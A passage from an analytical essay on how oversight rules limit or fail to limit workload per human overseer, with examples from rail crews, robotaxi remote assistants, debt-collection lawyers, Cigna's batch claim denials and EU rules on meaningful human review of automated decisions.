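- Mid-sized and small railways that had run one-person trains for at least two years before the rule took effect may continue, even with hazardous materials. They must notify the FRA, adopt certain safety procedures and fit a device that stops the train if the engineer becomes unresponsive.
- The same classes of railway may start new one-person operations after giving notice, provided they carry no hazardous materials.
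- The largest railways, and any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval. They must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be as safe as with two people, or safer.
- Certain tourist and passenger trains, remotely controlled trains and some loading operations fall outside the rule.

For the largest railways, this amounts to a headcount rule that they can avoid by meeting an adequacy standard. A railway that asks for approval must tell the FRA the maximum number of cars and the tonnage it proposes to run, and the FRA may attach conditions. The agency could therefore limit the length of a train with one person on board. The crew rule sets no length limit for a train with two.

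Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their claims by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had given the FRA broad discretion over safety and that the agency had used it reasonably. One of the FRA's main reasons for the rule was that trains were getting longer, which it said made them more complex and harder to run safely. In Arkansas in the 1960s, longer trains had likewise been an argument for keeping the existing crew.

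The ruling does not require the FRA to keep the rule. Under the standard the majority describes, an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it does not have to show that those reasons are better than the old ones. Repeal might therefore be easier to defend than the 2019 decision was, particularly if the FRA left state crew laws alone.

### Are two people safer than one?

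The railways' central complaint, that the FRA had no data to show that two people are safer than one, had some merit. In 2016 the agency said that it lacked reliable or conclusive statistics either way. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, noted that the final rule identified no accident caused by having one person instead of two. Even at Lac-Mégantic, Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident.

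The FRA relied instead on research into the mental demands of the work and on accounts from railway staff. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and got the child's attention. Other witnesses described conductors who had opened a blocked crossing for an ambulance or helped a colleague who fell ill. These accounts show that a second crew member can matter, but not how often, or whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

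Better statistics would be hard to get. The largest railways all use at least two people on their main lines, so there are few comparable one-person trains to study, and accidents serious enough to settle the matter are rare. The majority thought it unreasonable to make the FRA wait for better data.

None of this establishes how much train two people can safely manage. The closest thing to evidence in the ruling is that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. Crews on the big railways stayed at two or more throughout, so the rise is consistent with longer trains overloading them. But Branch objected that the FRA had not connected the increase to train length or crew size. Also, if the rate is per train-mile, longer trains could push it up even if each ton of freight were as safe as before, because the same freight would travel fewer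 train-miles. The argument that defeated Arizona's limit, that fewer trains mean fewer chances of a collision at a crossing, also still has some force.

### Did crew rules make trains longer?

The history fits the claim that headcount rules allow volume per overseer to rise, but it gives much less support to the claim that they cause the rise.

Railways lengthened their trains whether or not a law fixed the crew. By the 1940s, freight trains of more than 70 cars were standard on main lines across the country, though only a minority of states had full-crew laws for freight. Today's longest trains also appeared before the federal rule. A crew requirement makes each train more expensive, which adds a reason to run fewer of them. But the effect in Arkansas must have been slight, because the third brakeman cost less than 1 per cent of freight revenue, and longer trains also saved on locomotives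 and the rest of the crew.

Union contracts, as well as laws, set the number of people on a train. Railways and unions settled much of the dispute over crew size by bargaining, as they did with firemen in 1937, and the Missouri Pacific had agreed to three brakemen on most of its main-line local trains regardless of the statute. Union contracts are probably also a large part of why the biggest railways still used two-person crews when no federal rule required them. But a contract that sets the number of people per train, like a statute that does so, lets the railway run longer trains with the same crew unless the union also bargains over length.

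The 2024 rule also has little effect on jobs for now. The FRA estimated its cost at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for seeking and keeping exemptions. The agency counted no additional wages because the largest railways already ran two-person crews. The railways replied that the real cost was the money they would have saved by moving to one-person crews. The majority called this speculative because the railways could still apply for approval, while Branch thought the failure to count labour costs was enough to set the rule aside. If the FRA's estimate is right, the rule creates hardly any jobs today and helps workers by making the next crew reduction harder. It doesn't protect the jobs lost when a railway combines two trains into one.

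A limit on cars per train would protect those jobs better, as Arizona's did, but not completely. The Missouri Pacific's fleet figures imply that the average capacity of a freight car rose from about 32 tons in 1907 to 43 in 1931. Together with the increase in running speed from 30 to 45 miles an hour, that would let the crew of a fully loaded 70-car train move about twice as much freight per hour of running without adding cars. A limit on tonnage would prevent part of that increase. A limit on ton-miles per crew member would prevent more of it, but would be harder to check from beside the track.

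Any state that tried to limit train length would have to overcome the 1945 decision. Congress would not, and the FRA might not need a new law. The Eleventh Circuit read the agency's power as covering every area of railway safety and did not require statistical proof. On that reading, the FRA could probably limit train length too, if it gave good reasons for the figure it chose.

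## Spreading overseers across more machines: driverless vehicles

Railways saved labour by giving each crew a longer train. Companies can't lengthen a taxi, so those that run driverless taxis take the person out of the car and put them in charge of several cars.

Chinese companies did this in stages. Wong reports in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* that the safety operator first sat in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, later in the back and eventually in an office. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Sun Jian, quit his job as a driving instructor in 2021 to ride in Pony.ai's test cars. At the time, he might have to take over from a car five or six times a day, and he expected fully driverless operation to be at least seven or eight years away. By the end of 2022, Pony.ai had permission to test cars with nobody on board, and Sun moved to a desk job.

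While the operator rode in the car, each car needed one person, whichever seat he took. From a desk, he could supervise several cars. A law that requires human supervision but allows it from anywhere lets the company decide how many vehicles each person supervises, unless the law also sets a ratio.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link, and can drive only one vehicle at a time. A remote assistant responds to requests for guidance from vehicles that drive themselves. One assistant can serve many vehicles because most of them need no guidance most of the time.

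When a robotaxi meets a road closure where a traffic officer is waving cars away, it sends the scene to an assistant at the remote centre and requests help. The assistant approves the car's own plan or suggests another route. The car's software then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and carries it out, delays it or rejects it. At Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Assistants also deal with passengers. Pony.ai's staff remind riders to fasten their seat belts and ask about earphones left behind, and one had to calm a rider frightened by an ordinary U-turn.

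Driverless lorries use the same arrangement. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's lorries act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely, and that if nobody answers they make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Aurora was one of seven American companies that described their remote staff to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, and his office published the replies together.

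Some of the seven also allow a little remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over a car that has stopped or is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. An assistant driving one car can't answer the others, so a company that often relied on remote driving would need many more people.

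### Waymo's 70 agents

The clearest staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). On 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty. For each hour an assistant is on duty, the fleet gives about 34 rides and drives about 340 miles.

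The number of vehicles per person is much higher if you count only the people on duty rather than everyone on the payroll. As at Norwick, filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers, so 70 posts need about 294, even before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Waymo therefore has about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty but about 10 per full-time job. If a rival ran an identical service and reported its whole payroll, it would appear to need four times as many people.

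Published ratios often leave this unclear. Wong cites an estimate by Goldman Sachs of six vehicles per remote worker but doesn't say whether it covers every shift. Cheng, in *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, reports that Peng expects little rise in the ratio of staff to vehicles as the fleet grows to 3,500. His operations staff include ground crews and logistics workers as well as people at screens, so that ratio covers more than remote workers.

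Waymo's count of 3,000 vehicles can also be misleading because it covers the entire fleet, including cars that are charging or parked. The average number of moving cars per assistant must therefore be lower than 43, and it probably varies a good deal between a Friday evening and four in the morning.

The figures are also out of date. Waymo operated in six US cities in February. By September it operated in 13 metropolitan areas and did not disclose its exact fleet sizes, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

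Waymo chose the number 70 itself. No federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California does regulate the training of remote staff, and Nuro, another of the seven companies, told Markey that the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based assistants. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) provides industry guidance on training, qualification and assessment. Waymo's ratio is therefore indirect evidence about headcount rules. It indicates how thinly a company will spread its staff when it is free to choose, and a rule requiring one remote overseer on duty per company would leave Waymo just as free, since it already has 70.

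### China's one-to-three ratio

China has tried to fix the number. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set different requirements for different vehicles:

- Buses and coaches must carry a driver or safety officer.
- Lorries must "in principle" carry a safety officer.
- Taxis must carry a safety officer if they are "conditionally" or "highly" autonomous.
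- "Fully" autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers in designated areas, if the city government agrees and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles.

One officer per three vehicles would mean 1,000 people on duty for a fleet the size of Waymo's with every car in service, about 14 times as many as Waymo had. But these officers would do a different job from Waymo's assistants. The guideline requires safety officers to be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. Drafting notes for an industry standard on the role, from the ministry's research academy (交通运输部科学研究院's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (2025)), describe officers who watch the vehicles and their surroundings even when nothing is wrong, and who take over or have the car pull in if an incident is serious enough. Waymo's assistants wait for requests instead of monitoring the cars. One person can't watch 43 video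 feeds attentively, so the Chinese job description limits the ratio even without a legal minimum.

In the academy's notes, customer service staff reassure passengers, and safety staff on the ground help at the scene of an incident. The one-to-three ratio covers neither group, so a company could meet it and still overload the people who answer passengers' calls.

The ratio also counts vehicles rather than rides. Waymo's cars averaged about 19 rides a day in February. If Chinese robotaxis went from 19 to 38 rides a day, each remote officer would be responsible for twice as many passengers.

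It is unclear whether the ratio is still binding. The academy quoted it in January 2025 as the ministry's position and mentioned no change. The guideline was still a trial version, and the Georgetown University research centre that translated it had not seen a final version by October 2025. However, according to a newsletter passage reproduced by Human Progress, the requirement "has since loosened", though the passage includes no details of an amendment or a city that changed the rule. According to the same passage, Pony.ai reported one remote operator per 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

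If that is right, Pony.ai had nearly seven times as many vehicles per person as the guideline allows. Perhaps cities had relaxed the rule, although the guideline mentions only their power to make it stricter. Or the company may have counted only the assistants who answer requests, and not the separate safety officers who watched the vehicles.

Another sign that practice had moved away from the text is that Pony.ai's commercial robotaxis run without an officer on board. Engineers normally call a car "highly" autonomous if it drives itself only in certain areas or conditions, and "fully" autonomous if it can do so anywhere. Robotaxis that serve particular districts would normally count as highly autonomous, and so would need an officer.

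China is also tightening its rules on the vehicles themselves. A mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

### Counting drones per company

American regulators face the same choice of what to count in Part 108, a rule the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that companies would have to employ an operations supervisor to oversee overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights.

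The proposal also sets fleet limits that vary by type of permit. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists limits of 50 drones for demonstration flights and one for recreational use, with no limit for flight tests. A company that wants a larger fleet than its permit allows needs a certificate, which brings stricter safety management and training requirements and more FAA supervision.

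A limit on drones per company doesn't limit drones per person. A company with 50 drones could divide them among ten coordinators or give them all to one without breaching the fleet limit. The proposal contains separate limits on flight coordinators (Autonomy Global, 2025, *White Paper Part 108 NPRM*), and the final text should show whether they restrict how many drones one coordinator may watch. The FAA sent that text to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making it public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

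### The figure that seven companies withheld

Even an accurate ratio is of little use for judging workload unless one also knows how often the vehicles need help. A Waymo assistant covers about 340 miles of driving per hour on duty. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. With the same 43 vehicles per assistant, the assistant would be busy for 57 minutes of every hour if the cars needed help every 3 miles, but for less than two minutes if they needed it every 100 miles.

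Senator Markey asked for this figure on 3 February 2026, in letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to give it. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number means little because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but not to counting the ones assistants answered, which an inspector would need to judge their workload.

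Motional came closest to giving a number. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026. If other kinds of request stayed as common as before, total sessions fell by almost 90 per cent. But the total could also have stayed the same if other requests had become nine times as common.

Markey's office also said the National Transportation Safety Board had found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice.

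The case does not show that the assistant was overworked. Staff in Senator Edward J. Markey's office suggest other possible causes, such as a delayed connection or unfamiliarity with American road rules. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, though Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. The case does undermine the assumption that an assistant's errors are harmless when the car makes the final decision, because the car could detect the bus and still followed the advice.

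Waymo judges its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, and suspends an assistant who makes a mistake until they have retrained. The pressure to be quick conflicts with the pressure to be right, and a long queue of waiting cars would presumably increase the pressure to be quick.

### When all the cars need help at once

Waymo plans its staffing from forecasts of requests by city, time of day and mileage. This works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, and works better as the fleet grows.

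Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours, at random times. On average, 25 cars will be getting help at any moment. The number will typically vary by about five either way, which is the square root of 25. A company that wants a margin of three times that variation needs 40 assistants, or one for every 75 cars. With 30,000 cars, the average is 250 and the typical variation only about 16, so the company needs about 300 assistants, or one for every 100 cars. A larger fleet therefore needs fewer assistants per car, even if the cars never improve.

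The calculation depends on the requests being independent, but bad weather can make every car in a city need help at once. In September 2025, hail hit Beijing while Pony.ai's robotaxis were carrying passengers, and the cars' emergency systems pulled them over. An assistant whom Wong calls Yu Fei had to check that each car had stopped safely and phone the passengers still inside. She moved from car to car on her screens for several hours and described the work as "tense and incredibly busy". Wong mentions no injuries.

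The effect of such a storm depends heavily on the ratio. In the table, each car still needs one minute of help every two hours on an ordinary day. In the storm, every car stops at once and each takes four minutes to check.

| Cars per assistant | Share of an ordinary day spent helping | Wait for the last car in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 17% | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 43 | 36% | 2 hours 48 minutes |
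| 100 | 83% | 6 hours 36 minutes |

At 43 cars each, the assistants have plenty of spare time on an ordinary day, and a manager looking at monthly averages might reasonably conclude that they could take on more. At China's ratio, they would be idle almost all the time if they only answered requests. Staffing at that ratio is an expensive way to prepare for a few bad afternoons a year, and a regulator would have to decide whether passengers need it.

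Crowds can also cause a surge in help requests. When a pop group played in Guangzhou over the Labour Day holiday in 2026, Pony.ai's cars made about 3,000 trips at peak times over four nights. Many riders had never used a robotaxi before and pressed the help button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change destination. Such questions would leave the assistants with a queue even if the cars were driving perfectly.

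Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are stretched, calls in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last option is in effect a self-imposed volume cap. It prevents new trips from adding to the queue but doesn't help someone already in a stopped car.

Waymo shares requests among four centres in the United States and the Philippines, so when a storm hits one city, assistants who would otherwise be serving other cities can help. This should get easier as Waymo expands into more cities, because any one storm will affect a smaller part of the fleet. A software or network fault could still affect the whole fleet.

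### If nobody answers

The companies reply that a busy assistant puts nobody in danger, because the car does the driving, makes its own emergency stops and can pull over if no help comes. Waymo told Markey that its requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. It also reported 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. If the cars are that safe with 43 to each assistant, the road-safety case for a much stricter ratio is weak.

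The companies add that cars need less help as they improve. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially. Pony.ai's assistants describe the same trend, saying that the company's cars used to stop behind a vehicle parked at the roadside and wait for guidance, but now usually drive round it. Each assistant may therefore be overseeing more vehicles simply because the vehicles have improved.

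However, pulling over does not always solve the problem. Tesla justifies its limited remote driving by the need to move a car from "a compromising position" without waiting for someone to collect it. A car stopped in such a place needs help soon, and a long queue of requests delays that help.

The improvement also has to outpace the service's growth, or a fixed team will still get busier. Expanding to new cities can slow the improvement. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands, its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no script. Passenger calls may not fall at all, since better driving doesn't help a rider who can't find the luggage space. Waymo has said it will adjust its staffing as the rate of requests changes, but federal law doesn't require it to.

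This reply, like the productivity one, does not answer the complaint about jobs, because a company whose cars need less help can add cars faster than it adds assistants. Waymo says its expansion also creates work for mechanics, electricians and depot staff, and that assistants are a small part of the total. The other jobs depend on how much maintenance and charging the cars need, so a rule about remote overseers would not create or protect them.

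## Shortening each review: mass sign-off and the demand for meaningful involvement

Waymo can add cars without adding assistants because a car needs human attention only when it requests help. A rule that requires a person to review every item prevents this, but reviewers can still spend less time on each one. Some debt collection lawyers and insurance doctors have cut their review time to seconds per signature.

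### One lawyer, 138,000 lawsuits

A company that sues a customer over an unpaid credit card bill generally needs a lawyer to sign the complaint, the document that opens the case. *Complaint* (2014), filed by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) against the Atlanta law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleges that software and support staff chose whom to sue, worked out what each person owed and drafted the papers, and that the lawyers checked spelling and grammar, then signed. Between 2009 and 2013 the firm filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia. It had hundreds of support staff and between 8 and 16 lawyers at any one time.

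One of those lawyers signed about 138,000 suits in 2009 and 2010, or about 1,300 a week. Working 40 hours a week without a holiday, and doing nothing else, the lawyer would have had 109 seconds for each. The Bureau alleged that the firm expected its lawyers to take no more than a minute. At that pace, the signing would have taken about 22 hours a week, so the lawyer could have signed nearly twice as many in a 40-hour week.

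The firm had more lawyer time than it used. It filed about 70,000 Georgia suits a year. If 8 to 16 full-time lawyers had divided them equally and done no other work, they could have spent 14 to 28 minutes on each suit. They did have other work, but a few minutes per suit still looks feasible. A rule that required only a signature gave the firm no reason to spend that time.

The firm told Fox Business, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sues debt collection firm for mass-produced law suits*, that it strongly denied the allegations. Its *Motion to Dismiss* (2014) also pointed out that the Bureau had not accused the paralegals of doing their work badly, or identified a suit that lacked support in fact or law. That omission matters if the worry is about errors. The closest evidence of errors is that the firm dropped more than 40,000 suits after serving them, and routinely dropped suits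 when consumers responded. The CFPB believed this was because the firm often couldn't prove the debts, but a firm might also drop a sound claim because fighting over it would cost more than the debt was worth. Most of the people sued either settled or never turned up, so nobody tested the claims against them.

### What a lawyer's signature implies

No rule set a minimum time for reviewing a suit, so the Bureau had to argue that the signatures were deceptive. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors to imply falsely that a communication comes from a lawyer. Congress at first exempted lawyers from the Act because it trusted bar associations to police them. It repealed the exemption in 1986 when this policing failed.

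The courts developed a doctrine of "meaningful attorney involvement" from this ban. *CFPB v. Hanna* (2015), in which a federal judge refused to dismiss the Bureau's case, traces the doctrine to mass-mailed letters. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a lawyer had let a collection agency send letters with a copy of his signature, without looking at the letters or the debtors' files. The appeals court held that the letters weren't really from him. In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), another appeals court explained the harm by saying that a debtor who hears from a lawyer "knows the price of poker has just gone up". A collector who wants to benefit from the debtor's fear of a lawyer must have one who has actually considered the case.

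A lawyer can spend a fair amount of time on review and still fail this test. Rovner (2002), in *Nielsen v. Dickerson*, describes a Virginia lawyer who sent letters for a credit card company on about 2,000 accounts a month. He took about two minutes to review a page of forty accounts, or three seconds per account. He also said he spent two to three hours a day on this client, or between one and two minutes per account. His office checked the data for gaps, duplicates and bankruptcies. He lost because he was proofreading the client's data and never formed a legal opinion on whether anyone owed the money.

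His fee explains why. The client paid $2.45 per account, and 99 cents of that went to the company that printed and posted the letters. If he had spent ten minutes on each account, he would have earned less than $9 an hour before paying his staff, so the service was viable only if he spent almost no time on each one.

The CFPB and FTC's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2015) describes a New Jersey case in which a law firm's computers timed a lawyer's review. (The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, also enforces the Act.) At the firm, Pressler & Pressler, one lawyer was responsible for approving all the New Jersey suits, and did so by comparing each draft complaint on one screen with the client's data on another. The lawyer spent four seconds on the complaint against a man named Daniel Bock. That day the lawyer also reviewed 672 other complaints and approved all but ten.

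Workload doesn't fully explain the four-second review. An eight-hour day would have allowed 43 seconds per complaint, and reviewing all of that day's complaints at four seconds each would have taken 45 minutes. A cap of 600 complaints a day would not have helped Bock.

The trial judge ruled for Bock: "Whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it." The two agencies supported him on appeal but told the appeals court that it need not decide what review would be enough. In 2016 that court sent the case back on a separate question, whether Bock had suffered the kind of injury required to sue in federal court.

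The judge in the Hanna case also accepted that there was no specific standard for meaningful involvement and that each case depended on its facts. The firm said this made the law too vague to enforce. She replied that lawyers commonly understand that skimming a complaint for typing errors is not meaningful involvement. Her reply covers the extremes, but a firm still can't determine from it whether four minutes is enough.

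The Bureau does not always win. In an Ohio case over collection letters, the judge's *Opinion and Order* (2018) required it to prove its claims on the balance of the evidence. The judge found for the law firm, Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, concluding that its lawyers were meaningfully involved in the collection process as a whole. If supervising a process can be enough, at least for letters, there is no obvious limit to how many letters one lawyer can answer for.

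### What the Hanna order required

The Hanna firm settled in January 2016 without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $3.1 million penalty, about $9 for each of the Georgia suits. The *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2016) also set conditions for future suits. The firm must hold records that show the debtor's name, part of the account number, the amount claimed and, in a contract case, the contract terms, along with evidence that the debtor opened or used the account. If the original lender has sold the debt, the firm must have documents for every sale.

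The lawyer whose name goes on the suit must then:

- open the debtor's file in software that records the visit
- review the account records
- confirm that the debt is not too old to sue over, that no bankruptcy covers it, and that the debtor's identity and address are right
- certify that the suit complies with the order.

The order does not cap the number of suits per lawyer or set a minimum time for a review. It limits volume only to the extent that these steps take time. The table applies different review times to the 84,000 suits the firm filed in Georgia in 2010, its busiest year in the complaint. It assumes that lawyers spend 40 hours a week, all year, only on reviews.

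| Time per suit | Most suits one lawyer could review in a week | Lawyers needed for 84,000 suits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2,400 | 0.7 |
| 5 minutes | 480 | 3.4 |
| 10 minutes | 240 | 6.7 |
| 20 minutes | 120 | 13.5 |

With eight lawyers, the firm could in principle have filed as many suits as before, even at ten minutes per suit. Each review may take less time than that, because software can put all the records on one screen, and the order lets the lawyer confirm the debt's age, the bankruptcy check and the address by any method with a reliable track record. A database could do all three checks and leave the lawyer to accept the results.

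Myers (2016), in *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine*, advised other collection firms that staff can competently do many of the tasks, as long as lawyers keep final approval, make the key decisions and leave an electronic note proving that they reviewed the file. Myers also recommended a checklist. Notes and checklists help an inspector, but a hurried lawyer can rush through them too.

The requirement to hold documents may restrict volume more than the review does. Companies that buy old debts often receive little more than a spreadsheet and seldom get the account records. If the paperwork doesn't exist, the Hanna firm can't sue, even if its lawyers can review each case quickly.

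### Enforcement since the settlement

The order binds only the Hanna firm. Myers expected parts of it to appear in the Bureau's general rules on debt collection. In 2019 the Bureau proposed a safe harbour for lawyers who personally reviewed a suit and the information behind it, but it left the safe harbour out of the final rule in 2020. Other firms therefore still have to work out from court rulings what counts as meaningful involvement.

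There is little sign that the Bureau is making such cases a priority now. It has promised to crack down on "debanking" (closing customers' accounts for allegedly discriminatory reasons) and to avoid novel legal theories, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*. The second promise wouldn't prevent another Hanna case, because the doctrine dates from 1993 and isn't novel, at least for letters. But outsiders will find it harder to spot the next one, because the Bureau has decided to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). Complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to Berry (2026), *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. The Bureau blames some of them on credit repair firms and social media influencers, so the total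 is a poor measure of how many people have a real grievance.

Consumers can still sue under the 1977 Act without the Bureau, as Bock did. But Bock had a lawyer, and most people sued over a debt never respond.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records described in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). An algorithm compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed denials in batches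 without opening the patient's file, and one said that fifty claims took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, the required doctor's signatures on 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of one full-time job over those two months. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that period, which takes about 40 hours at the average pace. If each denial had taken five minutes, the 300,000 would have kept about 72 doctors busy full time.

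Cigna's documents also show that the expense of real reviews had kept the company from denying cheaper claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that it had therefore made sense to just pay the cheaper claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It was then paying for all of these tests without looking at the file. It estimated that the change would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per rejected claim. Cigna added the test, though those denials would have lost money with conventional reviews at a few hundred dollars each.

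So requiring a doctor to review each denial held volume down while reviews took substantial time, and the number of denials grew once each review took almost none. This is stronger evidence of causation than the railway case, where trains got longer with or without a crew law.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether the patient gets care. Muney defended the denials themselves, saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that checking each by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

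A list of codes can't take account of a patient's history, so a doctor's five minutes could catch mistakes the list makes. Cigna had weak feedback on those mistakes, since it expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself had found a deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

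In 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead. One issue is whether a doctor who signs off on an algorithm's result has made the decision that the insurance plan promises.

States have meanwhile tightened their laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and has barred AI tools from doing so. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 addresses batch signing more directly. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Neither law sets a minimum time per review or a maximum number of reviews per doctor. Arizona's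 law prohibits signing a batch of denials with one click, but it would take an investigation to find out whether a doctor who signed them one at a time had exercised any judgement.

### When the employer sets the hours

Neither the Hanna case nor Cigna's spreadsheets show how many decisions would have changed with a longer review. The patent study by Frakes and Wasserman gives a better idea, because it followed the same examiners through promotions that cut their hours per application.

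Each promotion cuts the time allowed by about 10 to 15 per cent, which no examiner would notice as a change in the nature of the job. Five cuts of 13 per cent leave half the original hours. A firm that raises its reviewers' targets a little every year could likewise halve the time for each review without ever deciding to.

The best evidence that the additional patents were worse is their poorer record at foreign offices. This evidence is indirect, because those offices apply their own law and can also be wrong. Frakes and Wasserman argued that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Doubling the time would require roughly twice as many examiner hours for the same number of applications.

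Haste also pushes each of these reviewers toward one decision. A rushed patent examiner grants the patent, a rushed debt lawyer files the suit, and a rushed Cigna doctor denies the claim. The law firm and the insurer make money from those decisions, so they have less reason to notice that reviews have become too short than the patent office, which has no great stake in any one grant.

The patent office shows that an employer can set expected hours for a complicated professional task. It uses those hours as a productivity target, so examiners are under pressure to finish sooner. A regulator could instead set a similar figure as a minimum, but would have to keep revising it as search tools improved.

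### Token and meaningful intervention in European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

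The word "solely" gives firms a reason to put a person at the end of the process. If a clerk's click counted as a human decision, Article 22 would hardly ever apply. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities therefore require oversight to be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

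In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had said too little about their qualifications and had not spoken to the drivers first. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that if a lender relies heavily on the score, producing the score can itself be the automated decision, even though someone at the lender formally decides on the loan. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person at the lender nominally make the decision.

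Workload has entered the test mainly through guidance. In guidance put out for consultation in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority says that time pressure can make human intervention ineffective. The UK's regulator advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they really assessed the cases, the decisions may legally count as solely automated. A 2025 UK Act has since defined solely automated decisions as those without "meaningful human involvement".

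An agreement rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. The New Jersey lawyer approved 98.5 per cent of the other complaints he saw on the day he approved Bock's. That might mean he wasn't reading them, or that the software had already removed most of the bad ones. Honest reviewers will also agree with machines more often as the machines improve. Review time is a useful second check, since 98.5 per cent agreement after ten minutes with each file suggests more careful review than the same rate after four seconds.

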